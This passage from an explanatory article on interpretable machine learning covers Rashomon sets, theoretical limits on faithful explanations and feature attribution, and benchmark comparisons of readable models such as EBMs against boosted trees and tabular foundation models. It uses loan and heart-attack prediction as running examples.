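Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. In the example with 20% flips, every accuracy gap between two models shrinks to 60% of its former size, so a tolerance of one point admits models that were up to 1.7 points worse than the best model on the true labels. In their 2022 paper, Semenova and colleagues proved that random flips cannot shrink the true Rashomon set, but noted that it may stay the same.

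The 2023 paper introduces pattern diversity to measure how varied the good models are. It is the average share of cases on which two prediction patterns from the set differ. Its upper limit rises with noise. For a best error rate of 5% and a tolerance of one point, the limit is 13%, and flipping 20% of the labels at random raises it to 38%. A higher limit does not guarantee higher diversity, so Semenova and colleagues also added noise to 12 datasets and listed every good sparse tree of depth four. The number of such trees rose on average. Diversity rose for most datasets but stayed about the same for two that were probably very noisy to begin with.

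They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Noise is also not the only cause, since large ratios appeared in clean datasets as well as noisy ones in the 2022 paper. A calculation with two bell-shaped groups of cases, separated by a single cut-off, suggests why. The set of good cut-offs was smallest when the groups' averages were about two standard deviations apart. It grew when the groups moved closer together, because many cut-offs were then equally mediocre, and also when they moved further apart, because many were then equally good.

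A follow-up paper, *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), examines how much simplification to expect at a given level of noise. It shows formally that several kinds of noise have the same effect as a penalty on complexity.

### Rudin's answer to Breiman

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses these results to reply to Breiman. If many different models are about equally good, some of them are likely to be readable, so a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity do not generally occur together. On this view, the Rashomon effect that Breiman described resolves the dilemma he posed in the same paper.

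Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, such as predicting crime, illness or loan defaults. In a noise-free problem, such as detecting a chair in a picture, the input determines the outcome. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language for this reason. Recognising letters and digits, the two areas where Breiman's forest did best by a wide margin, is also noise-free, so his results there are compatible with Rudin's claim.

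The claim also depends on what counts as simple. Rudin means models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, including GAMs and carefully optimised trees. Breiman, in Rudin's reading, was thinking of linear models and CART trees. For example, a GAM can capture that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, but a linear model cannot.

CART has a different weakness, which is that it never searches for the best tree as a whole. It chooses one split at a time by a rule of thumb and then prunes the tree. Rudin argues that Breiman mistook the limits of CART for the limits of decision trees. Rudin and colleagues support this with an earlier finding that CART rarely produced a tree inside the Rashomon set, even over many runs on parts of the data. This weakens Breiman's comparison as evidence against small trees in general, but it does not show that optimised trees would have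 matched his forests, because he did not include any in the comparison.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection at the time, telling Breiman that lenders could have both accuracy and interpretability. Hoadley had found that models with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that one scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin considers it the norm, and describes a similar experience from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. Complex methods did no better there than logistic regression, which the power engineers understood well enough to help correct the data.

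These individual cases don't show how often simple models match the accuracy of complex ones, which would take comparisons across many datasets. The mathematics supports a more modest procedure that Rudin and colleagues recommend for noisy tabular data, which is to measure the accuracy of black-box models first and then try to match it with modern readable models. They also want readable models to be the default for many high-stakes decisions, except where nobody needs a reason for the decision or a readable model isn't practical to build.

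### Limits of the argument

A good simple model helps the bank only if someone can find it. Finding the best sparse tree or scorecard is generally NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but specialised programs often succeed in practice. Rudin and colleagues report that one program took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for the FICO data, and another took 3.15 seconds to fit a sparse GAM. Other programs can list all the good sparse trees or represent the good GAMs within minutes for most problems of reasonable size. A bank that uses only standard software may still see a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, because that software may miss the best simple models.

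The size of a Rashomon set is also hard to establish, and depends on the class of models. Rudin and colleagues, for example, cite MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as a dataset with little noise and a large Rashomon effect, since almost any machine-learning method does well on it. But when Semenova, Rudin and Parr measured the Rashomon ratio for telling fours from nines in MNIST with decision trees of depth seven, it was among the smallest of their 38 datasets. Both can be true, because there may be many good models overall but very few good trees of that depth. A bank could not conclude from either result that it will find a readable model of the kind it wants.

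Noisy outcomes can still follow a complicated pattern, so noise alone does not guarantee that a simple model will do well. Suppose a label is 1 if ten independent, fair coin tosses give an odd number of heads and 0 otherwise, and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. A tree that checks all ten coins on every path can reach 80% accuracy, but it needs 1,024 leaves. A tree that checks at most nine coins on any path is right only half the time, because an unchecked coin can always change the answer. The argument fails here because no small tree is close to the large one, though real data rarely follow a pattern this difficult to simplify.

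How noisy a problem is also depends on what the bank has recorded. Breiman notes that noise often comes from unmeasured variables. A bank that adds a detailed history of each applicant's transactions may remove some of the noise, and a complex model may make better use of the new data than a GAM. The claim that loan default is a noisy problem therefore applies to a particular set of inputs and may stop being true when the inputs change.

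When the data have no noise and the pattern is complicated, the Rashomon set can be tiny. Rudin and colleagues accept that a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is then likely. They add that anyone who tries to explain a fixed black box with a simpler model faces the same problem, because the black box always gives the same output for the same input.

### The cost of clustering with a small tree

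For some tasks, researchers can prove that requiring a model to be readable makes its results worse. One such task is clustering, which sorts cases into groups without using any labels. In the version called k-medians, each of k groups has a centre, and the aim is to minimise the sum of the distances from all cases to their centres. An unrestricted method may draw the groups in any way that lowers this sum, and it may then be hard to say why a case belongs to a particular group.

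Moshkovitz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed using a small tree instead. Each question in the tree compares one input with a threshold, and each of the k leaves is a group, so anyone can describe a group with a few conditions. The "price of explainability" is the cost of the best such tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering, on the dataset where that ratio is highest.

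Suppose a shop has ten products and 20 customers. Ten customers have each bought one product, with no two buying the same one. The other ten have each bought all but one, with no two skipping the same one. The natural groups are light and heavy buyers. If their centres are a customer who buys nothing and one who buys everything, every customer differs from the right centre by one product, for a total difference of 20. A decision tree with two leaves can split customers by only one product. Whichever product that is, one light buyer ends up among the heavy buyers and one heavy buyer among the light ones. Those two customers each differ from their new centre by nine products, so the total rises to 18 + 9 + 9 = 36, or 1.8 times as much.

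With more products the ratio approaches 2, which is also the limit for two groups. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that the price for k groups is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)).

For ten clusters this comes to about 3.83, so there is always a tree with ten leaves whose error is at most about 3.83 times that of the best unrestricted clustering. The limit cannot be improved much for large k, because on some datasets every tree with k leaves has nearly ln k times the error of the best clustering. When the error is measured with squared distances, as in k-means, the worst-case ratio is far higher and grows at least in proportion to the number of clusters.

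These results are consistent with Rudin's claim, which is about typical noisy datasets, because they concern the worst possible dataset. On ordinary data, a tree may cluster almost as well as an unrestricted method. Clustering also has no outcomes to predict, so label noise cannot narrow the gap between simple and complex answers.

The loss of accuracy is also specific to one kind of readable model, the decision tree. In the shop example, the rule "more than five products" separates light from heavy buyers perfectly, and anyone can understand it. The tree can't use it because each of its questions can involve only one product.

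## Mathematical limits on short explanations of complex models

A simple model that predicts loan defaults as well as a black box does not necessarily explain the black box. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues measured 72.3% accuracy for boosted trees and 73.8% for a readable two-layer additive model. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so these two could disagree on as many as 53.9% of applicants, the sum of their error rates (27.7% + 26.2%). They probably disagree far less often, but similar accuracy does not guarantee it.

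A bank's boosted trees always give the same output for the same applicant, so noise in the loan outcomes does not make the trees easier to explain. None of the detail in their outputs is random, and an explanation that omits some of it may therefore be wrong. For this reason, Rudin and colleagues expect simpler explanations of the trees to be less faithful, even on data where a simple model predicts defaults just as well.

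### The complexity gap theorem

To prove that a short explanation must leave something out, researchers need a measure of a model's length that does not depend on how wastefully it is written. A model's Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that does the same thing as the model. The measure also applies to files. A file that repeats "01" a million times is long, but a one-line program can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. The shortest program that prints a million random bits is little more than a copy of them.

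The choice of programming language changes a model's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, by at most a constant. A program written in one language can run in another with an added interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the program. However, no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so it is more useful for proofs than for measuring a bank's model.

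Most possible models cannot be written as a short program. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 possible models that assign yes or no to each combination. There are fewer than 2^1,000 programs under 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 16 million of these models can be written as a program that short. Models trained on real data are not chosen at random from this set, and many have patterns that allow a shorter description.

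Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model g that approximates the original model f. Let K(f) and K(g) be their Kolmogorov complexities. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c for a certain constant c, there is at least one input for which f and g give different outputs. The proof is short:

1. Suppose g gives the same output as f for every input.
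2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) is at most K(g).
3. This contradicts the assumption that K(g) is smaller, so g must differ from f somewhere.

The constant leaves room for differences between programming languages. It can be zero if the same language is used for both lengths.

A single disagreement between an explanation and the model may hardly matter. Suppose a lender's model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, which makes 1,048,576 possible applicants, and follows one short rule with 1,000 exceptions scattered at random. Describing the exceptions takes about 11,500 bits, so the shortest program for the model is far longer than the rule. But the rule alone differs from the model for fewer than one in 1,000 possible applicants.

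Rao distinguishes worst-case error, the largest error on any input, from expected error, the average over the inputs that occur in practice. For yes-or-no decisions, the worst-case error is as large as possible if the explanation and the model disagree on even one input. The expected error can still be zero if no real applicant has that input.

Expected error can rise when the applicants change. If the lender advertises to a new group where the exceptions are common, the rule may often be wrong. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* proves that for any single simplified explanation, someone can construct a set of inputs on which it fails, and proposes exploring a set of explanations instead of relying on one.

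### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related limit that also covers systems with random outputs, such as language models and image generators. They show that the following conditions cannot all hold:

- The AI works in a complex environment, where the right outputs depend on the inputs in complicated ways.
- The AI performs well.
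- People can interpret the explanation of the AI.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

The proof rests on an inequality. In words, the AI's surprise at the right output plus the length of the explanation cannot be much less than the complexity of that output. In symbols, for an input x and output y,

−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Q(y\|x) | The probability that the AI gives to output y for input x |
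| −log₂ Q(y\|x) | The AI's surprise in bits, which is low when it performs well |
| e | A completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on x |
| L\|e\| | The explanation's number of characters times the maximum bits per character (7 for plain English text) |
| C(y\|x) | The length of the shortest program that produces y from x |
| c | A constant that is the same for every AI, input and output |

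Averaging both sides over inputs and outputs gives the result for a whole environment.

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any precision. Given those probabilities, a standard code can represent an output y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, so likelier outputs take fewer bits. The explanation and the encoded output together form a program that produces y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. The term 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

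Suppose the correct output is always the same patternless 1,000-bit string. If an AI assigns this string a probability close to 1, the surprise is almost zero, so a completely faithful explanation needs about 140 characters, ignoring the constant. For a million-bit string, it needs about 143,000 characters, the length of a short book.

Suppose the right output is 1,000 fresh coin tosses. Almost every sequence again has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but even the best AI can give each one a probability of only 2^−1,000. The surprise of each sequence is then 1,000 bits, so the explanation can be just "fair coin tosses". The inequality therefore requires long explanations only when outputs are complicated for reasons other than chance.

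Suzuki and Wang think human language is complicated in this way. Their evidence is that computers wrote poor text until large language models arrived. They acknowledge that their view is a hypothesis, and that nobody can confirm it by calculating the complexity of language.

Shortness serves here as a proxy for interpretability because researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. A short text can be incomprehensible, but nobody can understand a text that is too long to read, so ruling out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read English without a break for a year would take in about 4 billion bits. A small language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits even when each parameter is compressed to 4 bits, so reading it would take seven years. Publishing the model's code and parameters would therefore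 be a completely faithful explanation, but one too long to be interpretable.

The inequality places almost no limit on explanations of a single loan decision. A refusal is a one-bit output, which a tiny program can print, so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant. The explanation "The bank refuses this applicant" would count as completely faithful because it specifies the model's output for that input, even though it gives no reason. The complexity gap theorem is more relevant to the bank because it applies to the model's decisions on all applicants together.

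Suzuki and Wang conclude that, in most applications, people should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the purpose. But their definition of complete faithfulness is so strict that an explanation giving every probability correctly to three decimal places would fail it. The theorem sets no minimum length for such an explanation, so it does not show how much faithfulness people have to give up.

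### Ten bits and the language of explanation

The length of an explanation also depends on the language it is written in. The ten coin tosses in the earlier example can be written as bits, with a one for each head. A decision tree needs 1,024 leaves to tell whether the number of ones is odd, because it has to read every bit on every path, as *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties* explains. In English, the sentence "The answer is yes if the number of ones is odd" is enough. For 20 bits, the tree needs 1,048,576 leaves, while the sentence stays the same.

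This gap can grow without limit because a decision tree, unlike a programming language, cannot run an interpreter for other languages. If a bank cannot explain its black-box model with a small tree, the model may be hard to explain in any language, or a tree may be the wrong language for it.

The English sentence also relies on what the listener knows. Someone who doesn't know what an odd number is would need a longer explanation, such as "Start with a switch off, flip it once for each 1, and answer yes if it ends up on." A loan officer understands "high debt-to-income ratio" immediately, but an applicant may need to know how the bank calculates it.

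In Suzuki and Wang's inequality, the constant c accounts for this shared knowledge, because it depends on the program that interprets explanations. If that program already contained a copy of the bank's model, a single word could be a completely faithful explanation, and the inequality would allow this because c would be a large negative number. Shared knowledge makes little difference to the total length when a very large model is explained to a general reader, but it may largely determine the length of a short explanation between two loan officers.

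*Evolving Explanations* (2026) tested how detailed a natural-language explanation had to be to faithfully convey a formula that a program had fitted to data. The correlation between a formula's size and the detail needed was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation in detail. The formulas had 3 to 17 parts, so a wider range might show a stronger link. A formula can also be easy to explain faithfully even when it predicts badly. On one dataset, some formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variation in the data, yet 90% of the attempts to explain them succeeded.

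### Impossibility results for feature attribution

SHAP applies its rules correctly to the ten-bit task, but its explanation is misleading. If the bits are independent and fair, the average output is 0.5, and knowing nine bits does not change that. When the output is 1, SHAP splits the remaining 0.5 equally, giving each bit 0.05. Flipping any one bit would change the output from 1 to 0, but a reader might conclude from these small values that each bit matters only slightly.

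Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a broad group of methods can mislead users about how a model behaves near a given case. Their main theorem has four conditions:

1. The method is complete, which means that the shares add up to the model's output minus its average over a baseline, such as the training data.
2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, as in a GAM, each input's share depends only on its own function.
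3. The input can vary continuously around the case, and part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour the user wants to test for inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet the conditions on the method. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline case to the actual one. Neural networks of moderate size meet the condition on the model class, but linear models do not.

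Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls with income near a particular applicant. No way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all models whose output rises, and specificity the lowest across all models whose output falls. Their sum is at most 1, which the user could also achieve by tossing a coin.

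A model with only one input shows why. Completeness requires the input's share to equal the output minus the baseline average. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 30% risk for an applicant, and the predicted risk falls as income rises. If the average risk is 20%, income gets a share of +10 points. The bank then changes the model only for people with very different incomes, and the average rises to 40%. Income's share becomes −10 points, although a slightly higher income would still reduce the applicant's predicted risk by exactly as much as before.

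The theorem concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so it does not show that attributions are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore calculated how often attributions fail in a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a varies randomly around zero. At x = 1, the share and the slope had opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if f(x) = x² − x and the baseline has x averaging 0 and x² averaging 0.6, the output rises with x at x = 1, but the share is −0.6. In tests of neural networks on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to guessing in almost every case.

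Correlated inputs cause further problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that assigning shares to single inputs can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that assigning shares to whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are collinear, a complete ranking of them cannot be both faithful and stable across equally good models. For example, if the number and total value of missed payments carry almost the same information, one model may rely on the number and another on the value. Combining attributions across models, as the paper proposes, makes the ranking more stable, but the ranking no longer describes the particular model that refused the applicant.

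Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions that agree with the model's output for one case, then keep only those that would receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are, as a group, less flexible than the starting set, meaning less able to fit random labels.

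By this standard, a counterfactual is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are not informative if the model could be any decision tree. An applicant may learn that their risk would have been 9% without the missed payments. That gives the model's output for one more case, but its outputs for other cases could still be almost anything. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations provide no tangible information about complex models. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats other people, but it matters less to the applicant because the counterfactual is still true for them.

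### Partial explanations with stated errors

An explanation can become informative if it comes with a guarantee about the model. Günther and colleagues prove this for counterfactuals when the model's output is known to change slowly, and for SHAP values when the model is a shallow tree. Suppose the bank guarantees that a $1,000 change in income never changes the risk by more than one percentage point. If an applicant's risk would be 15% at an income of $50,000, it would be at most 19% at any income between $46,000 and $54,000. One counterfactual then shows that the applicant would be below the bank's 20% threshold throughout that range. The bank could also guarantee that an explanation holds across a region of inputs instead of at a single point.

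Explanations that cover only a small region of inputs can also be much shorter. Rao uses tables of values to approximate models whose outputs change at a limited rate. For example, a model might have ten inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and an output that never changes by more than the distance between two sets of inputs. Approximating any such model to within 0.1 takes a table of up to 16^10 entries, or about 1.1 trillion, though many models need far fewer. In a region where each input varies by only 0.05, a single number is accurate to within 0.08.

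Querying the model directly may answer a specific question better than an attribution does. To find out whether an input matters, a tester can change it at random and see whether the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for how often this works when the output changes at a limited rate. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the tester is looking for an effect of at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Five random changes then have a 92% chance of finding it, with no false alarms. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90%, which an applicant usually could not run, though a bank easily could.

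An approximate explanation needs an error rate measured on the people who will use it. Suppose a seven-leaf tree matches the decisions of the bank's boosted trees for 94% of applicants. If the bank refuses 20% of applicants and all the mismatches are among them, the tree is wrong for 30% of refused applicants. A counterfactual from the boosted trees would serve a refused applicant better. A regulator who wants an overview could still use the seven-leaf tree, as long as the bank reports its error rate for refused applicants separately.

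## Accuracy comparisons on tabular data

The mathematical arguments don't show how often a readable model is as accurate as a complex one on real data, so researchers train both kinds on the same datasets and compare their predictions. The best readable models usually come close to boosted trees, but newer black-box models are now well ahead of both.

### What makes a comparison fair

A bank that compares a GAM with boosted trees on its old loans has to test both on loans not used to train either, because a flexible model can partly memorise its training cases. It also has to tune both, because most training methods have settings, such as the number of trees or the size of each step, and a poor choice can make a good method look bad. If the bank tries 200 settings for the boosted trees and only one for the GAM, the result may reflect the extra tuning. Even a fair result on one dataset may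 not hold on another, so researchers compare methods on many datasets.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure of accuracy is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a model that predicts loan defaults, AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and three repaid, with predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, though a bank with a fixed threshold would then approve too many loans.

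The choice of datasets also affects the result. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand to build *TabArena*, a public benchmark for tabular data, and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, tables derived from images, datasets with formula-generated outcomes, and datasets with fewer than 500 training cases, among others. Only 13 of the 196 datasets in one earlier benchmark met their criteria.

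To treat the models equally, they try the default settings and 200 random alternatives for nearly every model, and choose among these settings by cross-validation on the training data alone. They then measure the error on held-out cases, and repeat the process on 30 splits of each small dataset and nine of each larger one so that a lucky split has little influence.

### GAMs against common black boxes

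In older work cited by Molnar and colleagues, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Zschech and colleagues describe a more recent comparison of five kinds of GAM with six traditional machine-learning models. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and transparency, but they used default or recommended settings instead of tuning each model.

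A larger study by an overlapping team fixed this. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. The team tuned the models' settings extensively and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs, or about 245 per combination of model and dataset. They again concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

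That claim rules out the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but GAMs could still be slightly worse on average, or much worse on a few datasets.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable models with one another in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used 216 real datasets to test nine methods that predict numbers and seven that predict yes-or-no outcomes. Four methods appear in both groups, so 12 are distinct. The methods include linear models, decision trees, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Each model got up to 50 rounds of tuning, within a limit of 100 minutes.

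For the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, the team measured R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average. EBMs and symbolic regression performed best, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. The ranking was stable enough that a dataset's properties, such as its size and how close it is to linear, helped predict which method would perform best.

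For the 79 yes-or-no datasets, the team compared methods by F1 score. For a model that predicts loan defaults, this score combines the share of predicted defaults that are real with the share of real defaults that the model catches. EBMs had a slight advantage, but most methods' scores overlapped and their order changed from one dataset to the next. Dataset properties did not reliably predict which method would score highest, so a bank choosing a readable model of default would have to try several.

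Billa and colleagues also found that methods designed to produce small models took much longer to train. The study cannot show how much accuracy a bank would lose by giving up boosted trees, because it includes no black-box models.

### The TabArena ranking in October 2026

TabArena ranks readable models and black boxes together. It uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, and counts a win whenever one model has a lower error than another on a dataset. If two models have ratings A and B, the first should win a share of

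1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

of datasets. A lead of 400 points corresponds to winning 91% of the time. The scale sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full table as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. Except for Kumo-Tabular and the random forest, which use default settings, the entries below combine several tuned versions of the same model:

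| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 19% | 28.0% |
| Linear models | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Improvability measures the size of the differences between models, which win rates do not show because a model can win often by tiny amounts. It is the percentage by which the best entry on each dataset would reduce a model's error, averaged over the datasets. If the best error is 100, the EBM's improvability of 20.6% corresponds to an error of about 126, and XGBoost's 17.8% to about 122. The EBM's error is therefore roughly 3.5% higher than XGBoost's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. These figures are approximate because the averages hide differences between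 datasets.

If error is 1 minus the AUC and XGBoost had an AUC of 0.800 on a typical dataset, the EBM would score about 0.793 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.828. A bank might accept the EBM's slightly lower score in return for a model that its staff can read, but Kumo-Tabular's larger lead is harder to give up.

The same table shows that XGBoost's advantage over the EBM depends on tuning. With default settings for both, XGBoost should beat the EBM on only 53% of datasets. The figure would be 65% with tuning and combining for both, and 72% with tuning and combining for XGBoost alone.

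The EBM's disadvantage is also much smaller for yes-or-no and other categorical outcomes than for numerical ones:

| Datasets | XGBoost, Elo | EBM, Elo | Expected wins for XGBoost | Extra error of the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 classification | 1,365 | 1,302 | 59% | about 2.5% |
| 13 regression | 1,444 | 1,150 | 84% | about 6% |

The regression figures are uncertain because they come from only 13 datasets. The EBM's rating there could be up to 190 points lower.

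### Foundation models for tables

Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model for tables, which is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of other tables. Many such models learn only from artificial tables. To use one, the bank supplies its old loans and a new applicant's row, and the network returns a prediction without further training. Cheng and colleagues built TabAbax, a model of this kind that has about 29 million parameters and ranked 11th in the table. Its prediction for an applicant depends on those parameters and on the old loans in the input, so there is no short formula to read.

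These models have improved quickly. When Erickson and colleagues launched the benchmark in 2025 with 16 models, only three were foundation models, and one of those could handle no more than 10,000 training cases. They found that foundation models did best on small datasets and that boosted trees remained competitive, though the best neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees after tuning and combining. By October 2026, newer models held the top 20 places. The highest-ranked of the original 16, a neural network called RealMLP, was 21st and should beat the EBM on 78% of datasets, compared with 98% for Kumo-Tabular.

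The lead may be smaller in everyday use. TabArena splits each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. A lender has to use past loans to predict future ones, and the economy may change in between. BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes splits by time and by group as well as random ones. Cheng and colleagues' BeyondArena results omit EBM but include the other main competitors. Kumo-Tabular should beat XGBoost on 86% of these datasets, down from 97% on TabArena, and XGBoost should beat linear models on 76%, down from 89%. BeyondArena also has more very large tables, so the different splits may not fully explain these drops.

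### A health survey on which ten models nearly tied

An average over many datasets may be a poor guide to any particular one. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack. They used answers from 442,067 people in a 2022 American telephone survey, of whom 5.7% reported one. On held-out respondents, the models scored as follows:

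| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| EBM | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8395 |

The other five models fell between the extremes. In 1,000 random pairs of people, each pairing someone who had had a heart attack with someone who had not, TabICL would rank about one more pair correctly than the EBM. The EBM was also much faster, scoring 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

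The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter, and statistical tests confirmed that the EBM was no worse than any other model by that standard. However, all ten scores lie within 0.0045 of each other, and even logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best. Almost any of the models could therefore have passed, so the result reflects the data more than it reflects EBMs.

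The choice of inputs affected accuracy far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies of this survey reported AUCs of about 0.89, and all ten models reached that level when given two more inputs: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Doctors often make such diagnoses and order such scans because of a heart attack, so these inputs partly reveal whether the patient has had one. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between the models.

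The models had similar overall scores, but both missed a larger share of past heart attacks in women than in men. With a single threshold for everyone, the EBM detected 89% of men's heart attacks but only 75% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. Because the EBM is readable, the team could see which terms involved sex. They edited those terms and adjusted the starting point for each sex, which reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Using separate thresholds for men and women reduced XGBoost's gap to about the same level, and this didn't require reading the model.

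The survey cannot show how EBMs compare with the latest foundation models, because the researchers did not test Kumo-Tabular. Kumo-Tabular has a rating of 1,920 on TabArena's classification datasets, against 1,405 for TabICL, so it should beat TabICL on about 95% of them. It might still have been no more accurate on this survey.

### Predictors built from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, connect the accuracy of simple models with the faithfulness of explanations. They reason that a good description of how a model uses its inputs should be enough to reconstruct its predictions. For SHAP, they do this as follows:

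1. Calculate SHAP values for many training cases.
2. For each input, group cases with similar values and average their SHAP values, which gives a curve.
3. For a new case, read one number from each curve and add them up.

The result has the same form as a GAM, but its curves come from explanations of a black box. Selbæk and Hammer built such predictors for random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They also fitted a GAM made of smooth curves directly to the outcomes. On the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUCs were:

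| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the four black boxes | 0.917 |
| GAM | 0.900 |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Curves from LIME | 0.845 |

The curves from SHAP keep 95% of the black boxes' improvement over guessing, but a linear model already achieves most of that improvement. The SHAP curves keep about a third of the black boxes' improvement over the linear model, and the GAM keeps half.

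Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another, as with missed payments and short credit history in the earlier boosted trees. An EBM with terms for pairs of inputs might have closed part of the gap, but the study did not include one.

They also prove that when inputs are independent, the best description of a black box with one curve per input omits only the interactions between inputs. If a bank explains its boosted trees this way, it keeps their more accurate predictions, but its applicants see no more than a GAM would show them, and the curves do not fully match how the bank decides.

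Selbæk and Hammer also measured how faithful the curves were to the black boxes. Across all 13 real datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, and the LIME curves for 54%. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a similar weakness in LIME when they applied it to their EBM, whose most important inputs they could read directly. Only about six of LIME's top ten inputs were among the EBM's actual top ten.

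### Whether noise explains the results

The heart-attack survey fits Rudin's argument that simple models do well when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone has had a heart attack depends on much that a telephone survey does not record, and ten very different models performed almost equally well. If yes-or-no outcomes tend to be noisier than numerical ones, the argument may also help explain why readable models trail by less in classification than in regression on TabArena, and why Billa and colleagues found no stable order among models in classification.

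But noise cannot account for the whole pattern. If nearly all of the EBM's errors on TabArena's classification datasets came from noise, no other model could do much better, yet the best entry on each dataset has on average 22% less error. Some of this is luck, since picking the best of 99 entries on each dataset favors those that happened to suit the test cases. But Kumo-Tabular, a single model, still has about 17% less error than the EBM. At least some of the EBM's error therefore comes from missing patterns that a more complex model can find.

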